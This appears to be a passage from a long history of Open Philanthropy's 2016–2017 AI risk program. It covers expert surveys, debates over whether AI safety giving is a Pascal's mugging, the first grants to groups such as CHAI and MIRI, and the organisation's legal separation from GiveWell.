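The conversations were a better way to look for counterarguments, because one good objection would have been enough. If one in ten AI researchers knew a decisive objection, the chance that none of 25 randomly chosen researchers knew it would be only about 7 percent. If one in fifty knew it, the chance would be 60 percent. These figures assume that anyone who knew the objection would raise it, but many of the conversations were short.

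Some researchers may also have been reluctant to criticize a possible funder. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought that the Future of Life Institute had been less frank about weaknesses in the grant competition because it needed to raise money from Open Philanthropy. The 2016 conversations were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how frank the researchers were.

A much larger survey took place at almost the same time. From May 3 to June 28, 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 responded. Some received a summary of Russell's argument that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective may produce terrible results. Their answers show a division that the phrase "generally supportive" could easily hide:

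| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point to an important problem? | 70 percent said it was at least moderately important, and 11 percent said it was not a real problem |
| How valuable is it to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI? | 63 percent said less or much less valuable, and about 8 percent said more or much more valuable |
| How much should society prioritize AI safety research? | 47 percent said more than it did then, and 11 percent said less |

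AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) described these results as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of arguments for AI safety. The results support the premises better than the conclusions, since most respondents thought the problem was real but most also thought other problems deserved attention first. This does not refute Karnofsky, who was asking where a donor's next dollar would do the most good. A researcher could rank AI safety below computer vision and still agree that another dollar would achieve more in AI safety, because almost nobody was studying it.

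The survey had its own biases. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, although the invitations did not mention the survey's topic. People who did not respond averaged about 4,500 citations, compared with 2,700 for those who did, so the survey may have missed some prominent researchers.

Later research fits the staff's impression that most researchers had not thought much about the danger. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts also knew the least about such ideas. This may explain their lack of concern, but people who think a danger isn't real also have little reason to read about it.

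### Plans and reservations

Karnofsky expected to look for four main kinds of grant:

- "shovel-ready" grants to existing groups and researchers, which the staff could investigate quickly
- technical research on accident risks, through academic centers, grant competitions, workshops or support for individuals
- independent analysis of policy and strategy, including how to prevent misuse
- fellowships and other programs for people who would understand both AI research and its potential risks

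He had found few grants of the first kind. This would normally have counted against a cause, because Open Philanthropy had more money than staff to spend it. He made an exception because he hoped a year of work would create better opportunities, but he warned that the staff might not recommend large sums for a long time.

He also set rules for the work. The staff would keep the benefits of AI in mind, seek a lot of advice before any major grant, concentrate on risks that could become global catastrophes, and prefer projects that could be useful under many forecasts. They would also rely on technical experts, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 competition if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners.

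Karnofsky was particularly worried about doing harm through publicity. He thought earlier efforts to draw attention to AI risk had contributed to inaccurate media coverage. More such coverage might lead governments to regulate too soon, which could slow down useful technology or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed such rules might then become hostile to any discussion of risk.

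In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy had guessed that its grants would make bad regulation less likely. It reasoned that governments might regulate AI anyway, and careful analysis could improve the rules. The public might also see less need for regulation if computer scientists were visibly working on the dangers. By 2016 Karnofsky considered premature regulation a real risk, and he was open to funding analysts even if they only argued against new rules for the foreseeable future.

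His preference for waiting assumed that governments would still have time to act once the dangers were clearer. But he also warned that AI might improve quickly and unexpectedly, leaving society less time to prepare. In that case, waiting would do more harm.

His other reservations were that he and his colleagues might be in an echo chamber, that planning for such a distant technology might be futile, and that catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent.

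### Objections from AI researchers

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars became the best-known objection. He thought human-level AI was far away because English-to-Chinese translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human learning worked very differently and that researchers would need new ideas. He also told Splinter that he did not know how anyone could work productively on such a distant problem.

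Russell answered that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to respond. Because companies and universities were already investing heavily in more capable AI, he thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

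This answers the claim that a distant danger can wait, but not Ng's doubt that anyone could do productive work on it. People preparing for an asteroid would know what they had to deflect, whereas nobody in 2016 knew what transformative AI would look like. Karnofsky's list of technical problems answers that doubt more directly. The disagreement was also smaller than the Mars comparison suggests. Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016, but Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he did not object to other people "starting committees to study this" and only did not want to join one. The view that the danger is too distant remained common in 2025, when 42 percent of the experts in Field's survey agreed that AI better at research than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

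Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted Oren Etzioni's objection that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" as evidence that experts were less worried than celebrities such as Musk. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of prominent researchers who had taken the danger seriously. Such lists show that experts disagreed, but not how many were on each side. Karnofsky could accept Etzioni's distinction because his concern about accidents was limited to systems that pursue goals. But the distinction is reassuring only if developers choose not to build autonomous systems, and reinforcement learning researchers were already building programs that chose their own actions in games.

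Etzioni also complained that pessimists often ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the value of cheap electricity. The complaint applies even less to Karnofsky, who listed the same two benefits and expected AI to be good for the world on balance.

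## Whether giving to reduce AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky's May 2016 argument combined enormous stakes with a 10 percent chance that AI risk would matter within 20 years. Four years earlier, he had dismissed a similar-sounding argument for the Singularity Institute as a form of Pascal's mugging. A donor to AI safety relies on several probabilities, and whether the charge also applied to Karnofsky's own argument depends on which of them a critic has in mind.

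### The thought experiment

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. He wrote the number as two threes with four arrows between them. One arrow gives 3 to the 3rd power, or 27. Two arrows give 3 to the 27th power, about 7.6 trillion. Even three arrows give a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

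Anyone can write such a large number in a few symbols. One standard way to assign probabilities before seeing evidence favors hypotheses with short descriptions. A threat can become vastly larger while its description barely gets longer, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would pay, because it would have no common sense to stop it. He would have refused to pay but could not state the rule that justified refusing, and he left the puzzle open.

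One reader suggested that paying was as likely to kill the people as to save them, so the two possibilities would cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. With so many lives supposedly at stake, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities makes the calculation favor paying.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take Pascal's wallet and bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal sensibly replies that the mugger is much less likely to deliver that much.

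The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He gets Pascal to agree that the chance of the mugger keeping any promise, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion. Once Pascal has agreed to that figure, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet.

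Pascal's first reply was good, because a larger promise deserves a lower probability. He lost when he stated a single probability for every promise and let the mugger choose the payoff afterward. Karnofsky's 2011 adjustment prevents this by discounting larger claims more heavily. Bostrom's Pascal also values each additional happy day as much as the last, without limit. Someone who doesn't could refuse the deal.

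### The charge against AI charities

In a 2010 comment on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky set two conditions for work to prevent extinction. It should help humanity survive more than ordinary good works do, since those also help by adding to the world's money and skills. Its expected effect on survival should also be large enough that a donor who acted on it would not be falling for Pascal's mugging.

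Karnofsky made the charge more directly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Supporters had told him that even if the institute had weak arguments and unimpressive staff, its goal was so important that it deserved money "even at a tiny probability of success". He rejected this reasoning but added that the most prominent people associated with the institute, including Vassar and Yudkowsky, rejected it too. This criticism therefore applied to how some donors justified their gifts, and he had other objections to the institute's own case.

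The charge reached a wider audience in August 2015, after the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he reported that several people there had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI apocalypse. Some relied on Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom had argued that even if this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives.

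Matthews replied that the same logic could justify almost anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post that reprints part of his article, includes his example of a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. Matthews also thought the probabilities were made up. He wrote that a $1,000 gift to MIRI might reduce the danger by 10⁻¹⁷, making it a brilliant donation, or by 10⁻⁶⁶, making it worthless, and that nobody could tell which.

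In the Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander objected that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶, Matthews's lower figure for the chance that a donation works. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sweeps him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders has just ended in a tie. Alexander calculated the chance of all this as about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than Matthews's figure.

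Alexander was right that people cannot add zeros to a probability at will, but a donor also has to subtract the chance that a gift makes things worse. Suppose a program has a 0.100 percent chance of preventing a disaster and a 0.099 percent chance of causing one. Neither chance is tiny, but the difference is only 1 in 100,000, and a small error in either estimate could make it negative. Karnofsky had raised this concern in 2012, when he argued that the institute's work, if it affected the danger at all, would increase it.

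### Who was arguing from tiny probabilities

MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) rejected Matthews's description of its case. MIRI thought an AI catastrophe was highly likely if nobody acted to prevent it, and would have switched to other projects if it had thought the danger very unlikely. It did not want anyone to donate "just in case".

MIRI also clarified Bostrom's remark at the conference that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews seems to have concluded from it that Bostrom considered the whole cause speculative. Bostrom told MIRI he had meant that any one person in the audience was very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

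Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Robert Wiblin making the same comparison with numbers. Wiblin put a volunteer's chance of changing the result of an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning only because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort.

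A reader who had also attended the conference defended Matthews in the comments. Matthews had attributed the argument to attendees rather than to MIRI, and the reader had also heard people there use it. So the critics and MIRI were partly talking about different people.

Karnofsky had come to make the same distinction. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had long thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. He said he later learned, partly from a conversation with MIRI, that its staff did not rely on tiny probabilities. That conversation was apparently the meeting of January 2014.

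In the transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Karnofsky wrote the three-arrow number on a whiteboard to stand for how many lives the future might hold, and Yudkowsky protested that nobody could get a figure that high. Karnofsky changed it to about 10⁵⁰ and joked that this was almost the same. Yudkowsky called that "certainly the wrongest thing I've ever heard you say". He was willing to discuss a very large number that someone had tried to estimate, but not one that a mugger could have made up.

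This was good evidence about how MIRI's staff reasoned. It could not show that their probabilities were correct.

### Karnofsky's answer in 2016

In his May 2016 post on transformative AI, Karnofsky acknowledged that he had used the mugging argument against work on AI risk. He gave two main reasons why the argument did not apply to his own estimate.

The first was that his estimate came from an investigation that could have lowered it, whereas the mugger's victim has nothing to investigate. The second was that 10 percent fell in a range where he felt "mentally capable of distinguishing between different probabilities". He thought it would take at least six to twelve months of further work to bring his estimate below 10 percent.

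To illustrate the second reason, suppose a forecaster makes 200 predictions and gives each a 10 percent chance. About 20 should come true. If only 10 do, she has some reason to think that 5 percent would have been more accurate. She would need many millions of predictions to learn whether she can tell one in a million from one in 10 million. Estimates that small have to come from data or from multiplying larger probabilities, because nobody can learn to judge them by intuition.

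### Three probabilities

Karnofsky's answer covered the chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. A donor needs two more probabilities. In a 2015 comment on Carey's reply, a reader named Kosta had asked for evidence on three similar points: that AI was likely to go far beyond the human level, that this would probably be bad for humanity, and that people had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Kosta had seen good arguments for the second point but much weaker ones for the other two. Another reader called the third point the biggest bottleneck.

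The chance that a program prevents a catastrophe is the product of three numbers:

- the chance that transformative AI arrives in the period
- the chance that it would then bring a catastrophe if the program did not exist
- the chance that the program would prevent that catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001. Their product is 0.000005, or 5 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the program saves 40,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $100 million, that is $2,500 per life, without counting future generations. The 2013 Less Wrong reply to Karnofsky had put GiveWell's best aid charities at around $1,000 per life, so on these invented numbers the program is somewhat less cost-effective than those charities but in the same range.

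| Assumption | Chance that the program prevents a catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three numbers as above | 5 in a million | 40,000 | $2,500 |
| Transformative AI has a 1 percent chance | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 | $25,000 |
| Catastrophe has a 1 percent chance if it arrives | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| Program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it | 5 in 100 million | 400 | $250,000 |
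| Program has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing it | 5 in 10 billion | 4 | $25 million |

Karnofsky investigated only the first number. He was highly confident that it was at least 1 percent, so on his view an error in it should raise the cost no more than tenfold.

He gave no figure for the second number. His definition of a global catastrophe also included disasters that most people would survive, and the example overstates the number of lives at stake in those disasters.

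The third number, the chance that the money prevents the disaster, is the weakest because there is almost no evidence to constrain it. Karnofsky could name useful research problems and explain how grants might build a field, but a donor could not use either to determine whether $100 million has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the disaster. The cost per life differs ten-thousandfold between the two. Wiblin could estimate a volunteer's influence from vote totals and the number of campaigners, and elections happen repeatedly, whereas nobody had observed an AI catastrophe or a grant that prevented one.

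One can still arrive at a small third number reasonably, without inventing it. MIRI's reply to Matthews quoted a 2013 comment by Yudkowsky, who observed that when a large effort must either succeed or fail, each added dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. For example, if a worldwide effort costing $10 billion would have a 10 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, each $100 million would contribute an average of 0.1 percent, the figure used above. Yudkowsky thought the mugging charge would be fair only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and people used the payoff to shut down further discussion.

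This removes the appearance of a mugging but does not supply the missing evidence. The 10 percent figure for the whole effort is a guess, though people can at least debate a number in that range. The calculation also assumes that every dollar contributes equally. Early money might do more than average by attracting researchers to a new field, or less if later AI methods make the work it pays for useless.

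### How the size of the future changes the result

If a donor counts only people now alive, the most she can save is 8 billion lives, so nobody can persuade her to give by inventing a larger payoff. If an AI risk program's chance of success is too low, she can expect to save more lives by funding bed nets. The limit is much higher if she also counts future people.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), pointed out that humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. With a steady population of 8 billion and 80-year lifespans, about 20 trillion more people would be born in that time. The following table shows the chance of preventing extinction that a $100 million program would need to match a charity that saves a life for $1,000.

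| Lives counted | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | About 1 in 80,000 |
| 20 trillion people over 200,000 years | 1 in 200 million |
| Bostrom's 10⁵² lives | 1 in 10⁴⁷ |

These figures treat a future life as equal to a present one and ignore the later effects of saving people from malaria, but they still show where the charge of Pascal's mugging applies. In the first row, the donor has to argue that the program is fairly likely to work. In the last row, almost any program passes, and evidence about its quality hardly matters. The conference attendees whom Matthews criticized were reasoning from the last row, but Karnofsky's 2016 posts did not depend on it.

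### What philosophers say about tiny probabilities

Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas later showed, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), that refusing the mugger also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, and someone offers her a series of swaps. Each swap lowers her chance of success by 1 percent of its current level and multiplies the number of lives she would save by ten. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them her chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion.

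If she accepts them all, she has given up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. If she stops at some point, she turns down a vast gain to avoid a very slight loss of probability, and she would do so however large the gain was. They call this timid. Her only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes must lead to one of these three choices, and all three look wrong.

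Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) compares a charity that is certain to prevent one death from malaria with speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of allowing valuable life to continue almost without end. Wilkinson argues that the research can be the better choice, however small its chance of success, if the possible payoff is large enough. One of his reasons is that people who reject this conclusion may have to let their choices depend on facts that their gifts cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient civilizations.

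Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, partly because a person lives only once and cannot count on extremely unlikely gambles to average out. Hits-based giving relies on averages to some extent, since a funder that makes 1,000 independent grants, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, can expect about ten successes. Grants to prevent an AI catastrophe don't average out because they all concern the same event.

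Monton's own threshold was about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The chance of 5 in a million in the illustrative case is 10 billion times higher, so he would not ignore it. People also act on small chances in daily life. Most drivers wear a seat belt, though an American's risk of dying on a ten-mile drive is roughly one in 10 million. Monton and Wilkinson could both accept the calculation at these probabilities, and would disagree only about cases like Bostrom's billionth of a billionth.

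A much higher threshold could rule out the $100 million program. The 18th-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000. The program's chance of preventing a catastrophe, 1 in 200,000, is below that threshold, but the $10 billion effort it belongs to would have a 1 in 2,000 chance, which is above it. A donor who followed Buffon would therefore fund the whole effort but refuse to fund any hundredth of it on its own.

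## The first year of the priority and the separation from GiveWell, 2016 and 2017

When Karnofsky announced the AI priority in May 2016, he had found few grants that were ready to make. By the end of the year Open Philanthropy had recommended about $11 million for work on AI risk, as Karnofsky reported in his review of 2016. About half of it went to one new research center at the University of California, Berkeley. These were the main grants that made up the total:

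| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, George Mason University | $277,435 over three years | Analysis of one future scenario |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the center |
| MIRI | $500,000 for one year | General support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Early work on AI policy |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million over four years | Technical safety research |
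| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $1,995,425 | Reserves and new staff |

### Reasons for the first grants

Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios* dates the earliest of these grants to June 2016. It went to Robin Hanson, the economist whose argument for cryonics Karnofsky had criticized two years before. Hanson planned to study a future in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single company or state controls it. Open Philanthropy did not think this scenario was necessarily the most likely, but hoped other people would analyze other scenarios in the same way. Hanson had already outlined the project and would have moved on to different research without the grant.

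The Berkeley grant followed most directly from the decision to prioritize AI. Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates the announcement to August 29. Open Philanthropy had talked with Stuart Russell several times about funding his work, but they discussed a new center concretely only after AI became a priority. Russell did not plan to announce one without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy hoped the center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and make the subject a normal part of AI research. It knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks as Russell.

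The staff also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year, so the center would need other donors to spend that much. The reputation condition was weaker, because it required only one advisor's favorable opinion.

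MIRI received a grant less than a tenth as large, although MIRI (2016) called it the largest in its history. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent papers, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research plans. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisors' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might match the total output in about one to three years. The advisors also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

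MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not its research had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work, but outsiders also had no quick way to find evidence for it.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making the grant anyway. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about such problems the longest, was the most optimistic about it. The advisors agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written about the value alignment problem in depth since 2001. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude.

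Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Instead, in 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or about half of MIRI's budget. It explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. No outside academic had reviewed this result in 2016, because MIRI had not yet published it, so the review was new evidence. It was still one person's view, and the annual grant was now two and a half times as large. The grant was an example of hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy said that the balance of its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical, but that it now had better grounds to see a real chance that the research was extremely valuable.

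The Montreal grant supported Yoshua Bengio, whose laboratory trained many of the most talented people in deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio and his immediate colleagues $400,000 a year because he said that was the most they could use productively on safety (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It gave the other $200,000 a year to two professors at McGill University.

The Future of Humanity Institute put most of the money from Open Philanthropy into reserves so that it could make job offers before its academic grants arrived. Beckstead, who had worked there, investigated the grant. He considered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that additional money might achieve much less than the earlier money had, because much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, who already had funding and gave junior researchers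 relatively little guidance.

### The review after a year

In April 2016 Karnofsky expected the AI work to have "major opportunity costs" because he and Beckstead would have less time to choose causes, improve cost-effectiveness estimates and refine how Open Philanthropy published its reasoning. He accepted this for 2016, pending the review planned for the following year.

In his review of 2016, he wrote that the AI work had not forced Open Philanthropy to cut or suspend any other top-priority work, and that he planned to continue in the same way. But he reported spending less time than expected on several lesser goals, including better cost-effectiveness estimates and a summary of what the staff had learned from the history of philanthropy. He did not attribute this to the AI work, and the separation from GiveWell had also taken significant time. The AI work may still have displaced other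 work, as he had predicted, but only work that he was willing to delay.

Karnofsky felt much better informed about AI risk and still found it highly promising, but he did not think he could "point to tangible impact of our work yet". He could report more from criminal justice reform, where one grantee had helped pass an Illinois law and expected it to reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000. Most AI grants were less than eight months old and concerned a distant danger, so the lack of results was not a sign of failure. Without results to go on, Karnofsky renewed the priority on much the same kind of judgment that had led him to choose it.

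The amounts given to Open Philanthropy's four main causes changed more in the following year:

| Cause | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | About $11 million | About $40 million |
| Biosecurity | About $21 million | About $15 million |
| Criminal justice reform | About $20 million | About $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | About $15 million | About $20 million |

AI risk went from the smallest of the four to the largest, although Karnofsky had guessed that the totals would stay about the same. The increase came from Open Philanthropy's $30 million, three-year grant to OpenAI, which also gave Karnofsky a board seat. Without that grant, the AI risk total was $10 million, close to the 2016 total.

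In 2017 the staff also completed an internal review of what their AI grants had achieved and what they had learned. In his review of that year, Karnofsky wrote only that they might publish a summary later.

### Building two fields

Dewey explained the strategy to an effective altruism audience in 2017 by comparing a world where transformative AI arrives by surprise with one where professionals have spent years studying its dangers and criticizing one another's work. He thought the second was much more likely to have a good outcome, so Open Philanthropy would try to build professional fields to do this work.

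The plan also let the staff measure progress by how many good researchers entered the field, although they could not observe which grants helped in the long term. This partly replaced the feedback loops that Karnofsky had once wanted from every charity. But a field can grow without making AI any safer, and Dewey said he was not certain that growth was the right goal.

Dewey was more confident about technical research. University AI departments already had people with the right skills, but a new field needs professors, students and workshops all at once, and each is hard to get without the others. Open Philanthropy had held a workshop for current and potential grantees, was making small planning grants to professors, and hoped to offer fellowships to doctoral students that fall. Dewey argued that this was among the best approaches even if AI advanced quickly, because doctoral students already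 had many of the skills they needed.

Policy and strategy were harder. Dewey wanted people who understood international politics, the history of technology and machine learning, and he knew of no academic department that combined these subjects. "We're not really sure how to build this field," he said. The grants were scattered and experimental. A grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, for instance, paid for preliminary work led by Peter Eckersley, who had a background in technology policy. Good Ventures' *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts* dates the grant to November 2016.

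Dewey thought AI risk met the three criteria at least as well as it had a year earlier. Few other funders had entered the field, and researchers had been easier to interest than he had expected. He still thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He gave a specific year so that the forecast date would not always be 20 years away.

Open Philanthropy increasingly believed it could do the most good if AI arrived that soon, so it asked whether each project would be useful in that case. The technical advisors thought MIRI's main research did poorly on this test. The larger grant to MIRI therefore depended on MIRI's other strengths, or on a willingness to make exceptions for unusual ideas.

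An audience member asked whether anyone could slow AI development until safety research caught up. Dewey doubted it, because the rest of society was putting so much money and pressure behind developing AI. He added that much safety research required fairly capable systems to study.

### Why the two organizations separated

Throughout the first year of this work, Open Philanthropy was still legally part of GiveWell. GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* describes the arrangement in June 2015, when GiveWell employed all the staff and paid the expenses, and Good Ventures gave GiveWell enough to cover half of those expenses. GiveWell's staff recommended grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them.

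Karnofsky wrote in June 2017 that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would not have chosen to merge if they had met for the first time that day. By 2016 most of the staff worked almost entirely on one or the other. Some people misunderstood what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund because they associated it with GiveWell's demand for strong evidence. Karnofsky also valued GiveWell's reputation as thorough and "relatively non-controversial" and did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable work to damage it. He did not mention AI, but research on AI systems that did not yet exist was an obvious example of such work.

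He had hoped to finish the separation by the end of 2016, but it was more complicated than he expected. GiveWell had to sell part of itself to a new company whose managers would include three of its directors, Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld. GiveWell's board excluded them from the decision and assigned the negotiations to four others, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer. GiveWell also hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm.

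On April 25, 2017, the directors without a conflict of interest voted unanimously for the sale. According to GiveWell, the company paid $2.65 million for assets that included intellectual property, and the sale closed on May 31. The separation took effect the next day. Fifteen employees moved to the new organization, including Karnofsky, who resigned as GiveWell's co-executive director and left Hassenfeld in sole charge.

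The outside valuation was an important safeguard because GiveWell was negotiating with people it depended on. Good Ventures paid for about a fifth of GiveWell's operations. According to GiveWell's *Revenue projections and current assets* (2017), GiveWell was also counting on Good Ventures for another $2 million to $3 million to cover Open Philanthropy's costs since the previous October, which Good Ventures had not yet committed to pay. Readers could check only part of the process, because GiveWell did not record the April meeting, citing confidentiality. GiveWell (2017) published detailed minutes but removed the terms of the sale from them.

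The two organizations stayed close. They still shared an office, Hassenfeld still spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on Open Philanthropy, and about nine other GiveWell employees provided some services to it. GiveWell's *Minutes for the June 6, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017), from less than a week after the separation, lists eight directors present, three of whom also managed the new company. Gibson and Steinmeyer had just resigned from the board, mainly to make it smaller.

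### A company instead of a foundation

Karnofsky and his colleagues chose to make Open Philanthropy a limited liability company because a private foundation would have restricted the time staff could spend on opportunities outside ordinary charities. Had it become a foundation, money given for its running costs would have been tax-deductible. While still part of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy had occasionally recommended such opportunities, including an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat. As a company it could also recommend political donations, for instance to candidates for district attorney who supported criminal justice reform. Karnofsky still expected the vast majority of its recommendations to go to ordinary charities.

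The company's five managers were Tuna, Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger. The company employed the staff but did not hold the grant money or make grants. A staff member investigated each grant, Tuna and Karnofsky approved the recommendation, and Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund usually paid. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends gifts.

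Under this division, the charities that paid the grants still filed the tax forms required of nonprofits, but the company did not. These forms are public and include leaders' pay and spending on operations. GiveWell's board raised Hassenfeld's salary from $175,000 to $200,000, according to its public minutes from June 2017. Open Philanthropy no longer had to publish anything similar about Karnofsky.

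The best argument for the arrangement is that it openly reflected who had power. Moskovitz and Tuna controlled the money before and after the separation, and no nonprofit board could have made them fund a grant they opposed. The company also gave its staff more ways to pursue a goal, and it kept GiveWell's donors from being associated with speculative grants they had not chosen to support.

The main drawback of the separation was the loss of independent oversight. Two of the five managers were the donors, two were senior staff, and the fifth, Hassenfeld, ran GiveWell, which relied on the same donors. GiveWell's other directors had never controlled Good Ventures' grants, but they had overseen the organization whose staff recommended them. After June 2017, if Tuna and Karnofsky agreed on an AI grant, nobody independent of the donors and staff had a formal role in questioning it. Karnofsky promised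 to keep publishing the reasoning behind many grants, but this was voluntary. Two months later, Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing most of its staff's relationships with grantees.

The AI program gained little from the new legal form at first. All the recipients of the 2016 grants were universities or nonprofits, which a private foundation could also have funded.

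## How the 2016 forecast stands in December 2026

In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Just over half of that period has passed, and AI has not clearly met any of his three tests. Forecasts made in 2026 range from a probability not much above his to roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at almost everything before 2028.

### Revisions by Open Philanthropy's researchers

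Karnofsky had expected further research to support his estimate, and his colleagues later did some of that research.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used "biological anchors", meaning comparisons with the brain and other biological processes, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She then estimated when better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would make this affordable. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that this gave about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI earlier, according to *Biological Anchors* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

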